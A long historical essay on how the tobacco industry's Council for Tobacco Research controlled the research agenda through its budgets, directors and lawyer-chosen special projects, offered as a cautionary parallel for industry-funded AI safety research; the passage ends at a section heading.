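# Industry-Controlled Safety Research: The Council for Tobacco Research and Its Warning for AI

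## What the Council for Tobacco Research was

The Council for Tobacco Research funded scientific research on smoking and health for American cigarette companies from 1954 to 1998. Until 1964 it was called the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its founders told the public that scientists with no stake in the cigarette trade would guide an inquiry into whether smoking harms health. The Council had no laboratory and instead gave money to university and hospital scientists, who published thousands of articles with it. The money came from the companies with the most to lose if research showed that smoking was harmful, and for decades those companies kept telling smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes dangerous.

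### The evidence by late 1953

Hardly anyone in the United States died of lung cancer in 1900. By 1935 the disease killed an estimated 4,000 people a year, and that estimate nearly tripled over the next decade. Cigarette smoking had risen first, from about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 to more than 1,300 in 1930 and more than 3,000 in 1950. Harvard historian of medicine Allan Brandt gave these figures in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, his sworn testimony for the US Department of Justice's fraud case against the cigarette companies.

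Smoking and lung cancer had risen together, but that was weak evidence that one caused the other. Some doctors attributed the rise in lung cancer to better diagnosis, others to car exhaust, asphalt or longer lives. Surgeons in the 1930s had noticed that their lung cancer patients nearly always smoked, but they had no comparison group. The studies of 1950 added one by using the case-control method, which compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Ernst Wynder, then a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon who smoked heavily and doubted the cigarette theory, collected the smoking histories of 684 lung cancer patients across the United States. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill did the same with almost 650 patients, nearly all of them smokers.

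Because so many healthy people also smoked, Doll and Hill spent much of their effort on other explanations. They considered whether the comparison group was unsuitable, patients had exaggerated their smoking, or interviewers had heard what they expected to hear. They gave reasons for excluding each explanation and concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer. By 1952 they had nearly 1,500 cases and had taken up another objection, that an inborn trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. They knew of no evidence for such a trait, and said it could not explain why lung cancer had recently become so much more common.

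In December 1953 Wynder and Graham reported that they had painted tar condensed from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and that tumours grew on 58 per cent of them, by Brandt's figure. Mouse skin is very different from a human lung, but the result answered the complaint that the case against cigarettes was only statistical.

Results from prospective studies were still missing. Such a study starts with healthy people, records who smokes, and waits to see who falls ill, so illness cannot distort anyone's memory of their smoking. Doll and Hill were already following some 40,000 British doctors this way, and the American Cancer Society had begun its own study, but results from both began to appear only in 1954.

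Brandt testified that the researchers themselves had reached a categorical view on smoking and cancer by late 1953 and that a medical consensus followed by the middle of the decade. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), deciding the government's case in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, placed the consensus later, at the Surgeon General's report of 1964. At the trial itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*, Brandt acknowledged that some prominent researchers still had doubts in the 1960s. A company could therefore truthfully say in January 1954 that not every expert agreed, but not that the evidence gave no indication either way. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a research scientist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the literature for his employer and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy, prolonged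 smoking and cancer. That September, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had called the association strong enough to count as "proof within the everyday meaning of the word".

### The founding

*Time* and *Reader's Digest* reported the findings to the public, the *Digest* under the title "Cancer by the Carton". Sales and share prices fell. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, called together the heads of the major companies, who had not met as a group since 1939 because of a price-fixing conviction. Every big manufacturer except Liggett came to the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December 1953, the date on a memorandum about it. Brandt puts the full meeting on 14 December and a smaller one on the 15th, at which four executives accepted a plan from the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. On 28 December the company heads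 approved the new committee.

Hill and Knowlton's role went well beyond publicity. It was the most influential public relations firm in the country, with steel, oil and aircraft companies among its clients, and its head, John Hill, had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. The tobacco executives had in mind a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information". Hill expected that a campaign that only called the link between smoking and cancer "unproven" would look self-interested, so he advised them to sponsor research and put the word "research" in the committee's name. As Brandt explains in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, an extract from his 2007 book, Hill reasoned that everyone discounts advertisements, but that the industry could use science's reputation for disinterestedness. His staff began looking for scientists who were sceptical of the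 link.

The aim is plain in the private papers of those weeks. "There is only one problem – confidence, and how to establish it," Hill and Knowlton's people wrote in an early assessment. Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson and soon to be the Council's first chairman, wrote on 15 December that cancer research could be "only half an answer" and that public relations was the other half. He also expected trouble over how to handle "significantly negative research results". These papers are good evidence of why the companies wanted a research body, but they cannot show whether its research was any good.

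Many researchers had urged the industry to give its money to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, arguing that the public would believe only an independent assessment. The industry chose instead to set up a programme that it controlled.

The industry announced the choice on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. An annotated copy, *Jan. 4, 1954*, gives an estimated audience of 43 million Americans, a figure from papers filed in a Florida lawsuit in 1995. The signatories said there was no proof that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and that statistics against cigarettes could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They accepted the public's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They pledged money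 for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" and advised by a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

The companies named no sum or date in their pledge. They did not promise to publish what the scientists found, or say what findings would change their minds. The outside scientists were to "advise" the committee, which left the decisions with the committee. In the same advertisement, the companies also answered the question they were promising to investigate: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

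On 21 January an Assistant Attorney General wrote to Hahn asking for details, and Hahn sent back a paper on the committee's origin and purpose. According to the paper, the committee would aid research into tobacco and health, "particularly into the alleged relationship between the use of tobacco and lung cancer", and would stay out of its members' business affairs. Its plans from the first month also included taking the advice of lawyers drawn from the member companies' own counsel or nominees.

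### How the Council worked

The fullest description of the Council's structure is the *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.*, testimony given for the companies in the same federal case. McAllister, a biochemist, joined the Council's staff in 1983 and was its last Scientific Director. Fourteen organisations founded the Council, seven of them cigarette companies and the rest mostly associations of tobacco growers and warehouses. After 1971 a board of directors approved the annual budget, which the companies then paid. For many years the board consisted of two representatives from each cigarette manufacturer. Until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive.

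The Scientific Director, a salaried employee with a research background, ran the scientific programme and made the final decisions on grants. The first was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist. The Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of university, hospital and laboratory scientists, advised the Director and read and scored grant applications. None of its members had worked for a tobacco company. The Council paid them $600 to $700 per meeting day in 1983 and $2,000 by 1997.

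McAllister testified that, as far as he could tell, the directors never chose among grant applications, apart from a 1978 resolution that allowed the Council's lawyers to check whether projects were legally permissible. He may well be right, but the companies still had a good deal of power, because the directors set the total funding every year and fixed the salaries of key employees, presumably including the Scientific Director's.

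Brandt testified that W.T. Hoyt, the executive director, had started as a Hill and Knowlton employee and had no scientific training, and that a group of the firm's executives and company scientists picked the Scientific Director. The offices were in the Empire State Building, one floor below Hill and Knowlton's, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Little's deputy, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, which the industry set up in 1943 to fund work supporting its position. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* treats his move as a way for the tobacco industry to learn from the sugar industry. That is a reasonable guess, but the move alone doesn't show what he taught anyone.

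Money left the Council by five routes:

| Route | Years | Who received it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Grants-in-aid | 1954–1999 | University and hospital scientists, for projects they had proposed and the Scientific Advisory Board had rated |
| Research contracts | 1970s and early 1980s | Mostly commercial laboratories, for studies the Council commissioned |
| Special projects | 1966–1990 | Scientists whose studies the companies' lawyers helped to select, outside the ordinary grant process |
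| Fellowships | 1955–1969 | Promising medical and graduate students |
| Scholars Awards | from 1992 | Junior medical school faculty |

Grants-in-aid were the core of the programme, and the part the Council advertised. The Council sent its annual reports, 40 in all, to the dean and the library of every American medical school. The reports summarised the published articles and listed the people it funded, and anyone could request a copy. The industry also publicised the spending, which it put at more than $300 million over some forty years.

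The Committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in January 1964, according to McAllister, or in March, according to Tobacco Tactics. In January 1971 it incorporated in New York as a not-for-profit company. The certificate of incorporation repeats almost word for word the statement of purpose that Hahn had sent to Washington in 1954, but omits the phrase about lung cancer.

In the spring of 1997, while the cigarette companies were negotiating with state attorneys general, the Council's chairman stopped approving new grants. Legal settlements with Minnesota and then with a larger group of states required the companies to close the Council, which formally dissolved on 6 November 1998. Scientists with active grants received their last payments by March 1999. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that Kessler's judgment later barred the companies from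 reviving the Council in another form.

### Where the evidence comes from

For most of the Council's life, outsiders could see little beyond its annual reports, its press releases and its grantees' articles. When Brandt visited the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, in 1986 to ask for historical material, an employee told him that outside researchers could not use it. John Hill had given his papers to the Wisconsin Historical Society in 1964, but the files on his clients stayed closed until 1989, and researchers could not work with them until 1992.

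Lawsuits changed this by forcing the companies to hand over internal letters, minutes and memoranda, which archives such as the one at the University of California, San Francisco put online. The first research based on the documents appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025). By the time of the federal trial, more than 40 million pages of industry documents were on the web, by the estimates Brandt cited, and the Council's own site held over 1.6 million. Few companies have had their private reasoning made public on this scale. The collection is still biased, because it holds what lawyers asked for and what the companies had kept. A striking sentence in a memorandum also does not prove that anyone acted on it.

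The two sworn accounts are slanted in opposite directions. Brandt charged the government $350 an hour, had never testified before, and worked from documents, with no first-hand knowledge of the Council. McAllister spent 21 years on its payroll, had testified at seven earlier trials, and was still its paid consultant. He saw the grant meetings himself from 1983 onwards, but for the three decades before that he relied on files and on what older colleagues told him. The two accounts mostly agree on dates, offices and procedures. They disagree about whether the Council was independent, and on that question the documents should count for more than either witness.

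### The question for artificial intelligence

AI safety research is research on whether artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. It includes alignment, the work of making these systems pursue what their makers intend. Much of it depends on AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because they hold the models and the computers needed to study them. A mandated safety share would be a rule or binding agreement requiring each developer to devote at least a set fraction of its money, staff or computing power to this research. Unlike the cigarette companies' promise, a mandated share would be a duty, and an AI developer may want its safety questions answered far more than a cigarette maker did. But a rule that covered only the quantity of research would leave each developer where the cigarette companies put themselves in 1954, paying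 for research into its own product and deciding how to run it. What does promised or required research produce when the party under suspicion controls it?

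## How the grant programme chose which questions were studied

The Council's defenders and critics agree that university scientists proposed the projects, other university scientists scored them, and the Council mostly awarded money according to the scores. If the companies shaped the research, they did so mainly before the scoring began, through the budget, the list of acceptable subjects and the choice of the people in charge.

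### The path of an application

McAllister described the procedure of the 1990s in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. A scientist telephoned or wrote to the Council with an idea, sometimes because a staff member or someone on the Scientific Advisory Board had suggested it. Applicants had to hold a post at a university, medical school or other non-profit research institution. The Council's staff scientists sent applicants a short preliminary form and passed each completed form to three Board members who knew the subject. If they rated the idea highly enough, the Council asked for a full application, with details of the laboratory, the applicant's training and the cost.

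The Board typically considered about 100 applications at a time. Two members wrote a detailed review of each, and they could ask for an outside expert's opinion. The whole Board then met in New York for two or three days, and the reviewers read out their critiques. The members discussed each proposal and scored it from 1 to 5 by secret ballot, unless everyone agreed that it had no chance. The staff averaged the scores and ranked the applications, and the Scientific Director decided which to fund and how much to give. He usually followed the ranking, but he might, for example, pass over a heart project for a lung project with a slightly worse score if heart research was taking too large a share. An award covered one year, but the Board expected most projects to run for three, and grantees had only to show reasonable progress to renew.

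The companies approved the annual budget, so they could enlarge, shrink or end the programme without giving an opinion on any application.

The Board decided which applications to fund and for how much until about 1957, when it gave the job of allocating money to a subcommittee of three. Two of the three, Clarence Cook Little and Robert Hockett, were on the Council's payroll. In 1968 the Board created a Planning Committee to recommend which areas the Council should concentrate on. From about 1971 this committee also read preliminary proposals and told scientists whether a formal application was worth making, and an Executive Committee did the same from 1973 until the early 1990s. So for about twenty years a few Board members encouraged or discouraged scientists before the full Board scored any proposals. Funders often do this to save everyone time, but it means the scores, which are the best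 evidence of the Board's independence, cover only proposals that had passed an earlier, less formal screening.

### Subjects outside the programme

Some subjects never reached the Board. McAllister testified that the Council turned away enquiries about better ways to grow tobacco because they did not concern health. It also refused to fund any work related to the commercial side of cigarettes, including their design and comparisons of the health effects of different brands. Staff told the few people who asked that an application would be pointless.

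McAllister understood that these limits came from antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may do together. That explanation is reasonable, since the big manufacturers had been convicted of price-fixing and the Justice Department had asked about the new committee within weeks of its founding. Whatever the motive, the rule prevented a research body devoted to smoking and health from studying whether one cigarette was more dangerous than another, or how to make a less dangerous one, which were among the questions that mattered most to smokers.

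The directors' 1978 resolution on legal checks added another restriction. For several years afterwards, the Council's lawyers read some grant applications and advised it on whether to fund them. McAllister understood that these lawyers also represented one or more of the cigarette companies.

His testimony seems to cover this episode under the heading "CNS Review". CNS usually stands for central nervous system, where nicotine has its addictive effect, so the lawyers were probably reading proposals about nicotine and the brain. They may have had an innocent reason, since research on nicotine can easily turn into research on cigarette design. But lawyers who defended cigarette companies also had reason to dislike a finding of addiction from the industry's own research body, and nobody reading their advice could have told the two concerns apart. A review like this can also influence which research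 is proposed without stopping many grants, because staff learn which subjects bring trouble and may steer applicants elsewhere.

### Clarence Cook Little and the choice of direction

Agenda control is the power to decide which questions are studied, whether or not the studies are honest. A funder can exercise it crudely, through budgets and lists of excluded subjects, or more subtly, by choosing the person who sets a programme's direction. At the Council, that person was Clarence Cook Little, who was Scientific Director from the summer of 1954 until he died in December 1971.

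Little was a prestigious recruit for the companies. He had been president of the University of Michigan and had an international reputation in cancer research. He had helped to create the inbred strains of laboratory mice on which much of modern biology depends, and was one of the first scientists to identify heredity as a possible factor in cancer. His 1959 list of the Council's research areas began with heredity, according to Tobacco Tactics.

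Little was a geneticist who had spent his life on inherited cancer in mice, so he would naturally look for the causes of cancer in the body's own make-up. We need not suppose that anyone told him to do so, or that he held his views for money. But that made the companies' choice of him matter more. Hill and Knowlton's executives, who helped to pick him, had been looking for scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer. Once Little was in charge, the companies could leave him alone and still expect a programme that gave heredity a prominent place.

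### What the money bought

From 1954 to 1999 the Council awarded 1,335 grants-in-aid to about 1,200 investigators at about 300 institutions. According to McAllister, it spent about $317 million, not counting the special projects. More than $300 million of this went to grants and about $15 million to some 30 research contracts. Scientists published at least 6,400 articles acknowledging the Council's support, almost five for every grant.

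More than half of those articles also acknowledged money from government agencies or public health organisations, so the Council cannot claim sole credit for them. The dollar total is also not adjusted for inflation. The Council was spending $18 million a year by the early 1990s, according to *Time*'s *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, and its own totals rose by $20 million in 1997. At that rate, nearly half of the money was spent after 1990, more than 25 years after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer.

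It is harder to say what the grants were for. The Council's published totals cover the whole programme without dividing it by subject. The best-known grants do at least show the kind of work the Council was proudest of. McAllister named seven grantees who won Nobel prizes:

| Grantee | Years of Council money | Nobel Prize | Subject of the Council's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruj Benacerraf | 1972–74 | 1980 | Surface molecules that distinguish cancer cells from normal ones |
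| Stanley Cohen | 1987–93 | 1986 | How a growth factor acts on its receptor on the cell |
| Harold Varmus | 1984–86 | 1989 | How particular cancer-related genes work |
| Ferid Murad | 1978–89 | 1998 | Nitric oxide as a signal in the heart and blood vessels |
| Louis Ignarro | 1997–99 | 1998 | Nitric oxide and the control of cell growth |
| Avram Hershko | 1992–94, 1997–99 | 2004 | How cells mark unwanted proteins for destruction |
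| Aaron Ciechanover | 1992–97 | 2004 | The same marking system |

These were first-rate projects on how cells and blood vessels work, but none was a study of whether cigarettes cause disease. McAllister connected some of them with smoking, though. The receptor that Cohen studied becomes more plentiful in a form of cancer that occurs in the lung. In 2005 McAllister was still referring to "the possible role of smoking in cardiovascular disease", which he said Murad's discovery had helped scientists to understand.

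The dates also make the list slightly weaker evidence that the Council could spot talent. Cohen won his prize before he received his first payment, and Hershko and Ciechanover had made their main discoveries around 1980, more than a decade before their first grants. The Council still advertised such connections. According to *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry*, it boasted of being one of the funders of Benacerraf's prize-winning research.

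Where McAllister did count, the results also suggest that the Council favoured basic biology. By his count, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* published the most Council-funded articles listed in the 1995 annual report. That journal covers biochemistry, and someone studying death rates among smokers would not normally publish there.

The most direct test of cigarettes that the Council paid for was to make laboratory animals breathe smoke and see whether they developed the lung cancers found in human smokers. The Council supported some of this work through grants from its early years, but most of the money for it went to commercial laboratories under research contracts. Those contracts made up less than 5 per cent of the Council's spending, and not all of them were for inhalation experiments. Tobacco Tactics concludes more broadly that the Council in its first decade rarely supported any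 research that might reveal a link between smoking and cancer. That seems fair, though the early inhalation grants were exceptions.

One innocent reason for this pattern is that in a grant programme the scientist supplies the question, and most biologists want to work on biology. Government funders had the same difficulty. At a meeting in San Francisco in 1968, Endicott, an official of the National Institutes of Health, told company and Council representatives that his agency had received "a rather limited number of proposals that are right on target" in smoking and health. He said it got specific answers more reliably by choosing a qualified scientist and negotiating a contract. McAllister likewise said that funders use contracts when they need the answer to a particular question and cannot expect anyone to apply with it. The Council had announced a particular question in 1954, but it then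 put about 95 per cent of its money into grants, which its own last Scientific Director thought poorly suited to such questions.

### Distraction research

A company can also benefit from funding distraction research. This is sound research into other causes of a harm, funded because it draws attention away from the company's product. The usual example from the Council's history is its support for Wilhelm Hueper, a pathologist who led the work on environmental cancer at the US National Cancer Institute.

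Hueper, a federal scientist, studied cancers that people developed because of their work. He argued, correctly, that asbestos caused lung cancer, which many employers at the time did not want to hear. He also thought that doctors had exaggerated the danger of cigarettes, and that industrial dusts and fumes explained much of the rise in lung cancer. The Council supported his work and helped to publicise it. His finding about asbestos was useful to the tobacco companies without any distortion, because their 1954 advertisement had already told readers that the statistics against cigarettes could apply to many other features of modern life, and asbestos was an example.

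Evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer weakens the case against cigarettes only if asbestos can explain the same deaths, and it cannot explain most of them. Nearly all the patients whom Doll and Hill interviewed in Britain smoked, while only people in certain trades and places breathed much asbestos dust. A worker can also be exposed to both, which is far more dangerous than exposure to either alone. Someone who read only about asbestos could still think that scientists were divided over which of the two caused the disease.

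Not every Council grant on another cause of cancer should be called a distraction. Heredity, diet and air pollution deserved study, and other funders were paying for research on them too. Whether a grant was a distraction depends on the funder's reason for making it, which is unknown for most individual grants, but we can judge the balance of the whole programme. That includes whether the tobacco companies funding it took as much interest in their own product as in the other suspected causes.

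### The case for the Council's independence

The companies gave a serious answer to this in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), arguing that their promises in the 1954 advertisement were not false when made and that the companies had kept them throughout the Council's existence. McAllister supplied much of the evidence.

He compared the Board with the study sections of the National Institutes of Health, the panels of outside scientists that rate applications for federal money. Both had experts evaluate and discuss proposals and vote in secret, and both funded the best-rated work. He thought the Board's members were, if anything, more experienced, and that staying longer gave them a better sense of how a field had developed. Some members came from the National Cancer Institute. Neither the members nor the outside reviewers worked for tobacco companies. The Board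 approved the research contracts as well as the grants.

Grantees worked at Harvard, Stanford, Johns Hopkins, the Pasteur Institute and the National Cancer Institute, among many other places. McAllister counted at least 35 grantees, about 3 per cent of the total, who were members of the National Academy of Sciences. He also pointed out that the Surgeon General and the Food and Drug Administration, neither of which had an interest in protecting cigarettes, had cited Council-funded research.

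There is also a scientific argument for the choice of subjects. In 1954 nobody could say how a healthy cell became cancerous. If cigarettes caused cancer, they did so through some chain of events inside cells, and a scientist who wanted to settle the question might sensibly start by working out that chain. On this view, a grant to study growth factors supported research on smoking and health, even if the application never mentioned cigarettes.

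Most of these claims are probably true. They show that the Board could recognise good science and that the companies did not tell grantees what to find, but they are much weaker evidence about the agenda. The Board, like a federal study section, rated the proposals that scientists sent in. But the federal government also had a National Cancer Institute programme that commissioned studies of smoking directly, and a Surgeon General who could gather the evidence and state a conclusion. The Council made much less use of commissioned work, and the companies that funded it were publicly denying that conclusion. The argument from mechanism also grew weaker every year. A cause can be established long before anyone knows how it works. John Snow traced cholera to drinking water decades before scientists accepted that a bacterium was responsible, and by 1964 the Surgeon General had drawn the same kind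 of conclusion about cigarettes. Research on mechanisms was still worth doing, but the public did not need to wait for its results.

Many scientists saw nothing odd in taking the money. *Science*'s *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) reported that tobacco companies were among the largest private funders of biomedical research. In a 1992 survey by the American Medical Association, 52 of the 95 medical schools that replied had received tobacco money. Such widespread funding helps to explain how the Council attracted such good applicants, but it doesn't show whether the Council was studying the right questions.

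Kessler did not accept the companies' claim that the Council was independent. She ruled that the companies had defrauded the public through a joint enterprise, and that the Council was part of it. Her opinion covers the selection and approval of the Scientific Director and the Board's members before it turns to the research. This order makes sense, because McAllister's evidence is strongest on how the Board treated applications, while the companies had the most influence over the people and money already in place when an application arrived.

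### What the grantees themselves believed

*What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards of cigarette smoking* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey of scientists funded by the Council, which had promised to find out whether smoking was harmful. The great majority regarded smoking as an addiction that causes a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. According to *Time*, 93 per cent of those surveyed "strongly believe" that smoking causes most deaths from lung cancer.

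The companies replied that they sponsored studies without regard to the results. K. Michael Cummings, who ran the survey at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, thought the grantees should consider the ethics of accepting the money.

Grantees who disliked the companies' public statements may have been more willing to answer the survey, so the true share could be lower than 93 per cent. The scientists were also giving their opinion of the whole literature, which by then included many Surgeon General's reports, and few of them had tested the matter themselves with Council funding.

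Even so, the result counts against the idea that the Council bought opinions, since a body that chose its grantees for their doubts about smoking would surely have ended up with more doubters. It is more damaging to the companies' public position. They cited the Council as evidence that they wanted the question resolved, and kept saying that nobody had proved the harm, while the scientists they had judged worth funding overwhelmingly thought the harm was real. Cummings and colleagues concluded that the industry was unwilling to accept even those scientists' opinions.

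### How sound research left the question alone

In *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, published alongside the survey in the *American Journal of Public Health*, the health economist Kenneth Warner (1991) accepted that independent scientists reviewed and selected the grants. He also described the funding as part of an industry strategy to create public doubt about whether smoking causes serious disease. The industry presented the funding as support for research into "the gaps in knowledge in the smoking controversy".

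Both descriptions can be true because good research on cancer raises new questions as it answers old ones. A programme that funds work on gaps can therefore continue indefinitely without anyone asking whether the existing evidence is enough. Each step in the Council's process was worthwhile. Staff checked that the applicant was qualified, the Board judged whether the project was sound, and the Scientific Director looked for a reasonable balance between research on hearts and lungs. But nobody was responsible for asking whether the next grant would bring the Council closer to a verdict on cigarettes, or what finding would be enough to reach one.

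The grantees could not easily reach an overall judgement either, because each of them saw and published on only one small part of the programme. The Board met to rate proposals, which did not require it to assess the combined results of earlier grants. Within the Council, the natural place for an overall judgement was the introduction to the annual report, which in 1962 ran to several pages on the general state of the science of smoking and health. The Scientific Director, an employee whose budget the cigarette companies set, generally wrote that introduction.

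## Projects chosen by lawyers and results held back

The Scientific Advisory Board's scoring is the best evidence of the Council's independence, but the Board never scored special projects. These were studies that the cigarette companies paid for through the Council but outside its grant programme, and the companies' lawyers had to approve them. Law firms also paid scientists directly, the Council commissioned experiments from commercial laboratories, and the companies did their own research. Most of the evidence that the industry chose studies for use in court, or held back results it disliked, comes from these other channels, while most of the Council's defence concerns the grants.

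### How a special project won approval

W.T. Hoyt, the Council's long-serving administrator and later its president, wrote out the procedure by hand, and McAllister quoted it in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. Someone Hoyt called only "X" brought the Council a description of a project and its cost. If the Scientific Director approved it, X then needed the agreement of the participating companies' general counsel. Only after getting it would X arrange for the scientist to apply to the Council with a research plan and a budget. The Council checked again with the Scientific Director, sent a letter of approval, and asked the companies for the money, dividing the bill according to the "Maxwell figures", the trade's usual estimates of cigarette sales.

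The grant programme began with a scientist's application, but for projects chosen by lawyers the application came near the end, after the companies' lawyers had agreed to pay. The Scientific Director could still turn a project down, and McAllister cited a 1976 memorandum in which the Director of the time reviewed and approved a renewal. But projects also needed the lawyers' approval.

Hoyt's note does not identify X. The US Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) maintained that lawyers recommended which projects to approve, helped administer them, and reported on them to the Committee of Counsel, a group of the companies' senior lawyers. Proposed findings are what one side asks a judge to adopt, so these claims were the government's case, not a ruling. Judge Kessler accepted the broad point, and her opinion treats the special projects as joint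 research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers.

McAllister's figures allow a comparison with the rest of the Council's work:

| | Special projects | Grants-in-aid and research contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 120 | 1,335 grants and about 30 contracts |
| Scientists | 69 | About 1,190 grantees |
| Money | About $18 million | About $317 million |
| Published articles | More than 300 | At least 6,400 |
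| In the annual reports | No | Yes |

The Council approved its last special project in 1986 and made its last payment in April 1990. Special projects took a small share of its spending. They produced roughly one article per $60,000, compared with one per $50,000 in the main programme, so they funded real research and not just opinions. At least 40 of the special-project articles also acknowledged federal funding.

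The Board knew that special projects existed. In December 1965 Clarence Cook Little told its members, one of whom worked at the National Cancer Institute, that the Council planned some pilot studies, short-term projects and other work unsuited to grants. According to the minutes, the scientific staff would start these projects at its own discretion. Hoyt's procedure instead gave the companies' lawyers a veto. Minutes are brief, and the arrangement may have changed after 1965, but a Board member who relied on Little's account would have thought scientists were in charge.

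McAllister described the special projects and the grants as completely separate. They had separate budgets, and he saw no sign that spending on one reduced the other, but scientists moved between them. In 1975 the Scientific Director told two Board members that an application from George Wolf, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grew out of a special project supported the year before "at the instigation of the industry". In 1980 he told others that Stewart Lonky, of the University of California, San Diego, had already finished the preliminary work for his proposal with money from a special project. Preliminary results make an application stronger. Even if the Board scored such a proposal only on its merits, the companies' lawyers would have helped to decide which applicants had preliminary results.

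### What outsiders could learn

The Council told recipients of special projects to disclose the funding. Its letters said that its records listed the work as a "Special Project" and that any acknowledgement should use those words. Most of the letters explained that this would avoid confusion with the Board's grants. McAllister did not know of anyone who had told a recipient to leave out the acknowledgement.

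Recipients followed the instruction unevenly. The phrase "special project" appears in the acknowledgements of just over 100 articles and presentations, about a third of the total. Some authors changed the wording, and others did not mention the Council at all. McAllister found similar lapses among ordinary grantees, so carelessness may explain much of this. Even a correct credit line did not reveal that lawyers had approved the study, and readers could have taken "special project" for a mark of distinction.

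The Council left the special projects out of its annual reports, its press releases and the totals it published for grants and spending. But its tax returns gave the amount it spent on them each year, and its by-laws, filed with the tax authorities, provided for their separate funding. Someone determined could have found these documents. NBC and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* asked for the tax returns in the 1990s.

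McAllister's career shows how easily the special projects went unnoticed, even inside the Council. He became its Research Director in 1986, while it was still paying for them. He knew they existed but could not recall learning anything about a particular one in the 1980s. A federal judge, H. Lee Sarokin, discussed them in a widely reported opinion in February 1992, and the *Wall Street Journal* described them a year later. In September 1994 the Council gave a House subcommittee a list of all the projects in its files. McAllister did not begin reading the files until 1997. He testified that nobody had ever told him the projects were secret. That may well be true, since the Council could keep them from being noticed by leaving them out of the documents that people read.

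### Witnesses and lawyers' accounts

The companies needed scientists who would speak for them in court and before Congress. In June 1974 a Lorillard scientist named Spears wrote that the industry had historically chosen its joint research programmes for purposes such as "public relations, political relations, position for litigation", rather than for specific scientific goals. The companies' lawyers asked McAllister about this memorandum only as it applied to grants and contracts. He answered that the Council had certainly not chosen those for such reasons in his time, and that he did not believe it ever had. He may be right, but the question left out the special projects, which fit Spears's description much better.

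The Justice Department alleged that an Ad Hoc Committee looked for potential congressional witnesses and assessed research projects by how useful they might be at hearings. McAllister had seen documents about such a committee of cigarette company lawyers. He said that it was not part of the Council and that, as far as he knew, the Council had no role in choosing congressional witnesses. If true, his answer clears the Council's staff but does not contradict the allegation about the lawyers.

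Seven recipients of special projects appeared in the government's list of alleged racketeering acts, including the psychologist Hans Eysenck and the Yale epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein. McAllister replied that the allegations about two of them, Eysenck and Domingo Aviado, seemed unrelated to research the Council had funded. The other five had published their findings and had also received federal money. That is a fair defence of their standing as scientists, but it does not explain why the companies' lawyers picked them.

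Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how tobacco companies directly paid consultants to prepare expert testimony for congressional hearings, attend scientific meetings and review the literature. Bero also names two law firms that paid for research, Covington and Burling, and Jacob and Medinger, both of which had several tobacco clients. Their lawyers chose the projects, which included reviews of the literature on addiction and on how particles lodge in the lungs. Others examined possible alternative causes of illness, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets.

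Kessler's opinion describes Special Accounts 3, 4 and 5, which the lawyers controlled, along with grants to institutions. The Justice Department alleged that the companies often paid the same scientist from several sources and kept funding special projects after they stopped using the Council for them. If that is correct, the end of the Council's special projects in 1990 mattered less than it seemed, because the lawyers had other ways to pay for them.

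Paying for research through lawyers also had a legal advantage. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, but confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice are usually exempt. A company that ran its research through lawyers could try to claim this exemption for scientific papers, and Bero concludes that the industry involved lawyers partly for that reason. Kessler found that lawyers told scientists what research they should and should not do. Mooney reprinted this passage of Kessler's opinion in *Seven Days to Go*.

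*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), by Bero and her colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, examined the lawyers' role. The researchers used all the documents available to them from Brown & Williamson, its affiliate British American Tobacco and other tobacco interests, including confidential reports on research and memoranda between industry lawyers. An anonymous source had provided some of the documents, Congress had released others, and the rest came from the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer.

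"Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program" found that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. The industry used the results to win good publicity, to draw attention away from tobacco's danger to health, and to influence policymakers, sometimes without revealing its part. The companies had told the public something very different about how they reviewed research.

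The researchers could not choose which documents they studied, and people tend to leak the ones that disturb them most. But a lawyers' memorandum about which studies to fund is direct evidence of how the lawyers chose, and other papers seem unlikely to reverse the finding. The finding should not be extended to the industry's whole research programme, however. Bero writes in her later chapter that lawyers and executives, rather than scientists, controlled the design, conduct and dissemination of the industry's research. That overstates their control over the Council's grants, which scientists proposed and the Board scored.

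### Hans Selye and stress

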